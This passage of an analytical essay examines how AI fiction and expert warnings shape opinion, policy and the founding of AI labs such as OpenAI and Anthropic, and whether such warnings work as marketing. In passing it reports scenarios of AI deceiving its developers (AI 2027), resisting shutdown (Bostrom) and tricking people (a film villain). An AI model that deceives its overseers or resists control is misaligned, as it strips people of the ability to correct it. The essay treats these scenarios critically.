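Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the influence of films more directly in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment with Americans on "killer robots", weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. This is only a correlation, and people who dislike the idea of armed robots may also like to watch films about them. In the experiment, the researchers reminded some people of science fiction before asking their opinion, which seemed to increase opposition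 among those who had seen the most of these films. This suggests that thinking of the films can affect people's answers, but it does not show that watching one permanently changes a person's view.

People may also oppose autonomous weapons because they fear a machine will rebel against its makers, which has little to do with the real risks. Many campaigners worry that such weapons will hit the wrong people or make killing easier, and both could happen without a rebellion.

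The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) was meant to frighten people about the right danger, drones that have no feelings or plans of their own and do exactly what someone has told them to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and they showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It opens with a product launch, where a cheerful executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell himself tells viewers that the film is a warning, which makes it clear that the film doesn't endorse the executive's sales pitch.

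At least one expert understood the film and disagreed with it. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that the story depends on several unlikely assumptions, including that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction and that nobody would find an effective defence. Russell and three colleagues published a reply. Their dispute is about technology and military policy, not how ordinary viewers reacted. The film was viewed millions of times online, but that is not evidence that anyone became more worried about autonomous weapons or more willing to ban them.

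### Fearing the wrong thing, or fearing nothing

A film about AI can frighten people and still fail as a warning if it teaches them to fear the wrong danger. Someone who has learned from *The Terminator* that the danger is a metal soldier that hates humanity may look for signs of hatred and find a polite chatbot reassuring. But experts fear a system with the wrong goals, which need not hate anyone or have a body.

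Another person may understand the experts' argument but dismiss it as science fiction because it resembles the plot of a film. This is a poor reason to reject it, because a film can depict something that is really possible. It is equally poor reasoning to believe in a danger because a film made it look convincing.

The closest evidence for this second failure comes from *The Day After Tomorrow*. Some German viewers apparently became less sure about climate change because the film's version of it was hard to believe, and some viewers in Norwich found it hard to separate the real risk from the fantasy. Films about AI could have the same effect, but the climate studies cannot show that they do, because the German viewers had already heard a lot about climate change before they saw it exaggerated, while many people saw killer robots in films long before they heard any expert discuss the risks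 of AI.

An experiment could test for both failures by randomly assigning people to watch scenes from a killer-robot film or from something unrelated, then giving everyone the same expert warning about AI. If the people who saw the robots were more likely to think the expert was talking about malicious machines, the film would have led them to fear the wrong thing. If they described the warning correctly but found it less plausible than the other group did, they would be dismissing it because of the film.

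### Presidents who watched the films

Some of these films also reached a president. The best-supported example is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he described the plot at a meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

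In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications. The evidence that *WarGames* influenced it is fairly good, because Kaplan identifies the question, the person who had to answer it and the document that followed. But his account is a reconstruction published more than 30 years later. Specialists had been warning about insecure computers since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The film probably brought an existing warning to the attention of someone who could act on it.

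The claims about *The Day After* are larger but less well supported. Reagan saw it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, credits the film and its aftermath with making the world safer, at least temporarily, than it had been for decades. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, writes that it "almost surely" helped hasten the end of the Cold War.

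These accounts do not fit well with the rest of the diary entry. Reagan went on to write, as quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, that his reaction was that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Meyer thought he was calling the president a liar, but Reagan found support for his own policy in the film. He nearly reversed what Meyer wanted to say about him, though he understood the film's main point, that nuclear war would be horrible.

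Overpeck found that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan went ahead and deployed new missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed talks on nuclear weapons. In his memoirs Reagan connected the film with his conviction that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he also wanted faster research into missile defence. He may well have been more anxious to avoid war after watching it. But Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that September, and in November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack. Reagan's diary is good evidence of how he felt about the film, but not of how much the film, rather than these events, influenced later policy.

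Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David, according to his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is the Entity, a rogue AI that tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed described the viewing to the Associated Press when Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. He said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

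Reed's remark suggests that Biden was already worried. Reed also said that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and learned how AI can clone a voice. The White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies on 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, and must have begun negotiating them earlier. Reed was also promoting the order, which gave him a reason to tell a good story about it. The film may have made the danger more vivid to Biden, but the government would very probably have issued an order on AI anyway.

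## Have warnings about AI encouraged people to build it?

Warnings about AI have probably encouraged some people to build it, including a few who started companies that now lead the field. The evidence comes mainly from responses to expert warnings. OpenAI's founders, for example, took these warnings seriously and decided that the danger was a reason to build AI before others did. Founders of AI companies also talk about films and novels that inspired them, but few of those stories were warnings, and there is little sign that the founders misread them.

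### The Torment Nexus

In 2021, shortly after Facebook announced that it would rename itself Meta, the writer and game designer Alex Blechman posted a joke on Twitter. In the joke, a science fiction author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company later proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*. The Daily Omnivore's *Torment Nexus* (2026) reports that critics now use the name for real products that copy something that went wrong in fiction.

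The British novelist Charlie Stross built an argument on the joke in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023), originally a conference talk. In a version for Scientific American, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, he wrote that rich technologists "have mistaken cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map". His examples include Elon Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos's orbital habitats, Peter Thiel's funding of AI and life extension, and the $10 billion that Mark Zuckerberg had spent on the metaverse, a shared virtual world that Stross traces to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

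The economist Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that hardly anything on this list comes from a warning. Science fiction usually treats space colonies and longer lives as good things, and it has helpful robots like R2-D2 as well as murderous computers. Smith also noted that Stross spends most of the essay arguing that older science fiction taught its readers elitism, racism and faith in technology. This complaint is nearly the opposite of the Torment Nexus, because it means the billionaires understood those authors and agreed with them. But Smith thinks they may simply have chosen books that matched what they already believed.

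Smith's argument is stronger than Stross's. Stross weakens his own case by saying that novelists use the Torment Nexus as "a cool setting for a noir detective story" (quoted in Willison, 2023). If so, many of these books contained no warning to misread. The America of *Snow Crash* is grim, but Stephenson evidently did not think the metaverse was the part to avoid, since in 2022 he co-founded a company, Lamina1, to build technology for one.

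Smith accepts one real case from outside science fiction, Michael Lewis's *Liar's Poker*. Lewis wrote it as a warning about the bond traders of the 1980s, but readers asked him how to get into bond trading. Like the admirers of Gordon Gekko, they may have understood the warning and wanted the job anyway.

### The stories that founders say inspired them

Founders of technology companies often name hopeful fiction as their favourite. In January 2026 Musk told Pentagon leaders that he wanted to "make Star Trek real" (Aeon, *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem*, 2026). *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects founders' comments on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people who no longer need money or jobs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the series the best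 picture of life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew on one of the novels in an essay about the good that AI could do.

Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich, so some of his wealthy admirers have either missed his politics or ignored them. They are reading a utopia selectively, which is different from reading a warning backwards. Boucher and McAvan doubt that the novels strictly determined what anyone built, and think founders use them as a ready-made picture to explain and justify their plans. They also quote the journalist Sam Freedman, who thinks technology leaders see the dystopias of 1980s science fiction as prophecies of a world they must escape, which would mean that those readers understood the warning.

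The best-documented case involving AI is Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system who also loves hundreds of other people and eventually leaves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it his favourite science fiction film. In a September 2023 interview, he called its idea of a conversational interface "incredibly prophetic" and said that it had "more than a little bit inspired us". Film Stories' *Her* quotes the interview and argues that he gets the film wrong. In May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, he posted one word, "her". He also wrote on his blog that the new model "feels like AI from the movies", according to Laptop Mag's *Sam Altman's GPT-4o joke is perfect for all the wrong reasons*.

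Altman took a design idea from *Her* and praised the film for predicting that people would talk to a personal AI. He did not say that the love affair was a good idea or that the film presents it as one, so his remarks don't show that he misread the film. They also don't show that he considered the film's doubts and rejected them. People can also disagree about how much of a warning *Her* is. Fortune (2024) called it a "dystopian romance", but viewers can reasonably see it as a love story in which nobody does anything very wicked.

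Altman, who is in a position to know, says that the film influenced OpenAI. But OpenAI did not need *Her* to think of a talking computer, since Apple had released its voice assistant Siri two years before the film came out. Jonze himself got the idea for the screenplay from a chatbot he had tried nearly a decade earlier, The Conversation reports. The journalist Karen Hao, quoted by Film Stories, suggests that people at OpenAI use popular culture to describe AGI because they have no definition of it. If she is right, *Her* was more useful for explaining the product than for inventing it.

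Part of what Altman left out of his praise has since happened. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Some of them complained about losing a companion.

Reading has also influenced less famous AI builders. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study based on interviews with 20 AI researchers in the UK, found that literature played a role in their choice of career and research topic and in how they thought about ethics. The sample is too small to show how common these influences are, and the study covered leisure reading of every kind, not just warnings about AI. Still, a novel may both draw someone into AI and make them more careful in their work.

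### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that he found it bizarre that people kept bringing up novels and films when he wanted to discuss the future of machine intelligence. His own warning, *Superintelligence* (2014), was a dense work of philosophy that became a bestseller. In it he argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because it might pursue a badly chosen goal and prevent anyone from stopping it. Thornhill's *Artificial intelligence* (2016) reports that he also sees AI as the world's greatest opportunity.

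Altman read Bostrom's book, and there is good evidence that he understood it. In early 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He also recommended the book there as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He explained that a machine could kill everyone without being evil, simply to get the resources that people use. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate the technology and pay for safety research. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

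About three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which became public largely through Musk's lawsuit against the company. A month later Altman defined the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He had also been working on a letter about regulation, and proposed holding it back until the project was under way.

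In Hall's terms, this is a negotiated reading. Altman accepted that the technology might kill everyone and that governments should restrain it, but he made an exception for a laboratory of his own.

The founders also changed what the warning was about. Bostrom feared a machine that nobody could control, but many of the founders' emails are about who would control it. Musk wrote in February 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By 2017 his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had the same fear about Musk. They told him his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports.

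The blogger Scott Alexander had pointed out the gap between these two fears within days of OpenAI's launch. In *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay that the Future of Life Institute republished, he wrote that he would weep with joy if a villain called Dr. Evil managed to use the first superintelligence, because it would mean that somebody could control it at all. When a correspondent sent Musk the essay, his co-founder Sutskever answered part of the objection. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing research was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment.

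These emails may be more candid than a press release, since people usually speak more freely in private. But Altman was writing to a possible funder who, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, gave $10 million to study the dangers of AI, so he had a reason to present the project as a safety measure. Both sides in a lawsuit also have reasons to publish whatever helps them. Still, Altman had published his fears before there was any company to raise money for, which is some evidence that they were sincere.

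Fear does not seem to have attracted OpenAI's first employees. In *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman told Bloomberg that the pitch was "just come build AGI", and that it worked because saying so was so "heretical" at the time. The appeal for such recruits was that somebody serious thought AGI could be built.

### Anthropic

The public record of Anthropic's founding is thinner and consists mostly of what the company has said about itself. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several former colleagues founded Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that its founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. It also argued for building large models on technical grounds, because some safety problems may appear only in large models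 and researchers need such models to study them. The "calculated bet" in Claude's constitution rests on much the same reasoning as Altman's 2015 email to Musk.

None of this shows that *Superintelligence* in particular led to Anthropic, though Amodei had read Altman's summary of its argument before most people. The link between warnings and funding is clearer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays with persuading him that AI could destroy humanity. He has since funded a great deal of safety research. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

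### "More to accelerate AGI than anyone else"

Yudkowsky has probably warned about AI for longer and more bluntly than anyone else alive. According to TIME (2023), he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99%. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

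*Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling, since Yudkowsky has said that he cried at night after OpenAI's creation. Even so, other evidence supports the part of the remark about DeepMind. DT Next reports that Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel in 2010 and that Thiel became an investor. Altman was there for the part about OpenAI, but he described it more than seven years later, in the middle of an argument. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally, given what the people who invented the methods contributed.

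An introduction to an investor is also not a warning. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and only later focused on the danger. Some of the people he interested in AGI may have been responding to his earlier enthusiasm.

### Two forecasts and a race with China

Two later warnings made forecasts with specific dates, and both entered the debate about competition with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He warned that nobody knew how to control systems much smarter than people and that the AI labs were easy to spy on. But he also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, through a government project if necessary, and that a comfortable lead would give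 it time to be careful.

Aschenbrenner recommended racing, so readers who came away wanting to race had not read him backwards. He later started an investment fund that bets on companies likely to profit from the growth of AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Its proposal closely resembles his, but that does not prove that his essay was the cause.

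*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, more clearly urged caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three others. In their story, an American company with a Chinese rival only months behind discovers that its best AI may be deceiving it. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and rebuild it more safely, and people survive, though a small group ends up with alarming power. Campaigners for a slowdown could point to the first ending.

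Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. That answer is not a backwards reading of the story, which itself makes pausing look risky by putting a rival close behind. A reader can worry about both the AI and the rival. The interview also does not show that *AI 2027* gave Vance his concern about China, which American politicians had been voicing for years.

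### How a warning becomes a reason to build

These cases have a common structure, which can be set out in steps.

1. To warn that a technology could destroy or dominate humanity, a speaker has to claim that people can build it and that it would be extremely powerful. A machine that cannot exist is no threat.
2. If listeners find the speaker credible, they become more confident that the technology is feasible and powerful as well as more afraid of it.
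3. Some listeners want that power, or want to keep it from somebody else.
4. If they think the danger is smaller than the speaker says, or that they can manage it, the warning has given them a better reason to build than they had before.

A simple calculation shows how this can go either way. Let *f* be the chance that a project succeeds, *d* the chance that success ends in disaster, *V* the value of a good outcome, *L* the loss from a disaster and *C* the cost of trying. A founder who cares only about the expected result goes ahead if

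*f* × [(1 − *d*) × *V* − *d* × *L*] > *C*.

Suppose *V* and *L* are both 1,000 and *C* is 20. Before hearing any warning, the founder gives the project a 1% chance of success and sees no danger. The left side is 10, which is less than *C*, so she does not start a company. A warning then persuades her that the chance of success is 10% and the chance of disaster is 20%. The left side rises to 0.1 × (800 − 200) = 60, and she starts one. If the warning had persuaded her that the chance of disaster was 50%, the left side would have been zero and she would have stayed out.

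This founder acts mostly on the claim that AI is feasible. In Altman's email, by contrast, the danger itself is a reason to build. Suppose the founder is certain that a rival will build the technology with a 30% chance of disaster, and believes that her own laboratory would have a 20% chance. She thinks that building it first would reduce the risk to everyone by ten percentage points. Her reason to start therefore grows stronger as she becomes more afraid of the rival.

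The argument's weak point is its assumption that her entry changes nothing else. If both laboratories hurry and skip tests, the chance of disaster may rise to 35% whoever wins, and she will have made things worse. Other founders can use the same reasoning to justify competing with her. OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google. Musk later fell out with OpenAI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. That July, he announced his own AI company, xAI.

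The physicist Leo Szilard had gone through something similar with nuclear weapons. In 1932 he read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, and the following year he worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He kept his patent on the idea secret because, as he later explained, Wells had shown him what it would mean. In 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, he drafted the letter signed by Albert Einstein that urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research. Szilard understood Wells's warning, and it led him first to secrecy and then towards a bomb.

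### Would AI have arrived anyway?

Much of the development of AI would have happened without the warnings. Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, about six months before *Superintelligence* came out. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, thanks to faster chips and larger datasets. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

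OpenAI's emails show that companies were already spending heavily on AI researchers. In February 2016 Brockman reported that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Companies pay such salaries for commercial reasons, not because they have been warned about AI. Commercial rivalry also influenced OpenAI's decisions. An email quoted on Willison's weblog shows that in October 2022 Altman told the board he wanted to release a small model before a competitor did, partly to make it harder for new projects to get funding.

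The case is stronger that the warnings affected who built AI, and perhaps when. Musk feared AI and promised to cover any shortfall in the $1 billion of funding that OpenAI announced. Without him, OpenAI might never have started, and neither might Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Google was holding back a similar chatbot, and a commercial race followed. The release could easily have brought some products forward by a year or more. Nobody can say how much, because Google or someone else might have released a popular chatbot soon afterwards.

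The anecdotes also come from an unusual group of people. Readers who start famous companies give interviews and get sued, so their motives become public. Someone who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decided against a career in AI leaves no such record. Ben Goertzel was already trying to build AGI when he wrote about the book. His long 2015 review essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, examined Bostrom's fears alongside the technology's promises. He carried on with his work, but he would probably have done so without Bostrom's warning. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would have to find people before they encountered the warning and see what they did later, and no such study seems to exist.

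The same warnings also produced much of what the people who gave them wanted. Musk's $10 million went to research on making AI safe. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023. In November of that year, 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in England to cooperate on the risks. But safety research can also help people build AI. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, as a step towards systems that do what their users want. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT.

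## Why are experts' warnings about AI heard as advertising?

Experts' warnings about AI sound like advertising to many people because a technology that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and many of the experts work for companies that sell it. Some critics who make this complaint think the experts are insincere. Others think that the experts mean what they say but help the companies anyway, that they are wrong about the danger, or that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

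### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which Africa Is a Country reprinted as *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026), quotes this definition and applies it to AI. Suppose a start-up says its software can read customers' emotions, and a critic warns that such software will end privacy. If the software doesn't work, the critic has helped the start-up by persuading people that it does.

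Vinsel has often aimed his complaints at academics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticised scholars who condemn the harms of technology in public and then study hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. By 2026 some people were applying his word "criti-hype" to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. This accusation is more serious because it implies that companies are dishonestly exaggerating their own dangers to win customers, not just that academics are mistakenly believing press releases. Vice had already mixed the two accusations when it introduced a podcast with Vinsel by joking that people who predict ruin are selling something.

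Critics who hear a warning about AI as an advertisement are reading it backwards, but they have usually understood what the speaker wants them to believe. The warning is more likely to backfire with investors, who may hear that AI could kill everyone and decide that it must be worth buying.

### Altman on "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected partners access to the model, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws. Around the same time its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his concern that AI could cause a serious employment crisis. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", as Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports.

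Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell a $100 million shelter, but only to customers they choose. He thought fear was probably the most effective way for a company to argue that it alone should control AI. He also granted that some of the safety concerns were real.

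Altman had a commercial reason to say this, and he had given similar warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes his 2015 blog post, where he wrote that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away". He also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If a chief executive's warning about his own industry must be marketing, Altman's warnings were marketing too.

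His bomb comparison also depends on whether the danger was real. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Anthropic therefore had some reason for caution. It also turned away paying customers by restricting access, though people may want a product more when they can't have it.

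### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The warning that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and who announced his resignation on X on 8 September. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him saying the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. Anticipating sceptics, he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

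Several of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but intended to keep building.

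More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg thinks growing hostility to data centres had prepared the audience. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep seeing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Leike or Sharma.

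### Are the speakers insincere?

People who think the warnings are insincere point first to AI companies' financial motives. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Jones calls the predictions self-promotion "masquerading as self-criticism", and argues that most companies would pay heavily for a tenth of the coverage. Merchant (2026) writes in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that he and others routinely accuse the industry of "doom marketing", or using the threat to impress investors, customers and governments. When AI companies ask for regulation, people may also suspect them of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

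However, some of what the insiders said would be strange advertising. A company about to sell shares has little obvious reason to want its head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products. If even this counts as marketing because it makes Anthropic look honest, then almost anything an employee says can count as marketing.

Many of the people who give these warnings have no AI product to sell. In his Prospect magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a non-profit institute. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that helped create modern AI, and left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about AI's dangers. The day after Coxon's resignation, Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate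 of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable".

People without a product to sell can still gain from warning about AI. Authors want to sell books, and Hinton's life's work looks more important if AI can end the world. Non-profits may also depend indirectly on the companies they criticise. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan adds that the next wave of such funding depends on the companies' share sales. But a non-profit that mainly wanted those sales to go well would be unlikely to investigate OpenAI's failures.

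Some of the harshest critics don't accuse Coxon of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth.

### What a resignation adds

A listener who can't tell whether a speaker is sincere can look for a costly signal, which is something an insincere speaker would be unlikely to do. This is why a resignation can be much better evidence of sincerity than a warning.

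In a hypothetical group of 100 sincere speakers and 100 promoters who do not believe in the danger, a speaker picked at random has a 50% chance of being sincere. If 80 of the sincere speakers and 60 of the promoters give warnings, 80 of the 140 people who warn are sincere, or 57%. A warning therefore gives the listener very little evidence that the speaker is sincere, because promoters can give one almost as easily.

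Now suppose that 20 of the sincere speakers would resign over the danger, but only 2 of the promoters would. Of the 22 who resign, 20 are sincere, or 91%. Resigning is good evidence of sincerity because it is ten times as common among sincere speakers as among promoters, even though fewer sincere speakers resign than warn.

In general, if *p* is the listener's starting belief that the speaker is sincere, *s* the share of sincere speakers who would do something and *r* the share of promoters who would do it, the belief afterwards is

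*p* × *s* ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *r*].

The table applies this to three listeners. Its last column assumes that, within each group, people who warn are as likely to resign as people who don't.

| Starting belief that the speaker is sincere | After a warning | After a resignation | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 53% | 60% |
| 50% | 57% | 91% | 93% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | 99% |

The three listeners can understand the same warning equally well and still disagree about the speaker. A very suspicious listener has little reason to change her mind when another chief executive signs a letter.

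Coxon's resignation cost him his Anthropic shares. He left after four months, and employees have to stay six before they own their shares, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told her. People who had earlier left AI companies over safety had presumably stayed long enough to own theirs. If Coxon had cared only about money, he could have stayed two more months and then given the same warning.

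But he still owned shares in OpenAI and would gain if talk of superintelligence raised their price, although he attacked the company in the same posts. He also became famous, and some promoters would give up a job for fame. If 10 of the 100 promoters would resign for the attention, only 20 of the 30 people who resign are sincere, and the listener's belief that he is sincere rises from 50% to 67%. How much a resignation proves therefore depends on how likely the listener thinks a promoter is to resign.

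A listener can be certain that Coxon is sincere and still not know whether he is right. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping were sincere enough to spend their savings advertising his mistaken prediction that Judgment Day would come that May.

Sincerity matters more for some of Coxon's claims than for others. He reports, from what people around him said, that his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone, and some of them have confirmed it. He also makes a forecast of his own, that AI may actually do so. Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation started such a debate. Coxon's rank is a fair reason to doubt his forecast, but it doesn't make him a worse witness to what people at the two companies think.

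### Can a sincere warning still sell?

The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be alarmist and still work as advertising. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, it can "surely handle some work emails". Investors have put enormous sums into AI and need to believe that it will change everything. People such as Coxon and Amodei, he says, contribute to the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

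Seymour adds that the danger can justify the business, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's "calculated bet". He notes that apocalyptic claims have not hurt the companies' valuations, and that internal reports suggested Anthropic was worth $965 billion.

This is the critics' most plausible claim, because there is already some evidence for it. Warnings helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start a laboratory, and at least one investor persuaded by such warnings, Jaan Tallinn, later put money into Anthropic. But neither Serazio nor Seymour shows that warnings raise share prices or sales today. Companies' products were also improving while their executives talked about extinction and their valuations rose. To separate these possible causes, a researcher could give investors the same description of a company, with or without a warning about extinction, and ask what they would pay for its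 shares.

Serazio has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI. The ones he describes show it organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy, so companies at least sometimes choose a much gentler message when they pay to reach ordinary customers. Fear may be bad for business with that audience. In April, Axios advised companies not to make customers feel that they must use a product or face severe economic distress, and noted that opponents had blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion in 2025. Many of those opponents were probably thinking about electricity bills and water rather than extinction. Still, a message that impresses an investor may also make a town council less willing to let the company build there.

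Merchant thinks AI will not exterminate anyone, but he too thinks the idea of extermination may strengthen the movement against AI companies. If he is right, the warning could raise money for Anthropic and recruit people to campaign against the company.

Even if warnings help companies, that is no reason to disbelieve the warnings. People who hear an accurate warning about a powerful product also learn that the product is powerful. A listener who dismissed every warning with this side effect could never learn from a warning that a powerful product is dangerous.

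### Are the warnings wrong?

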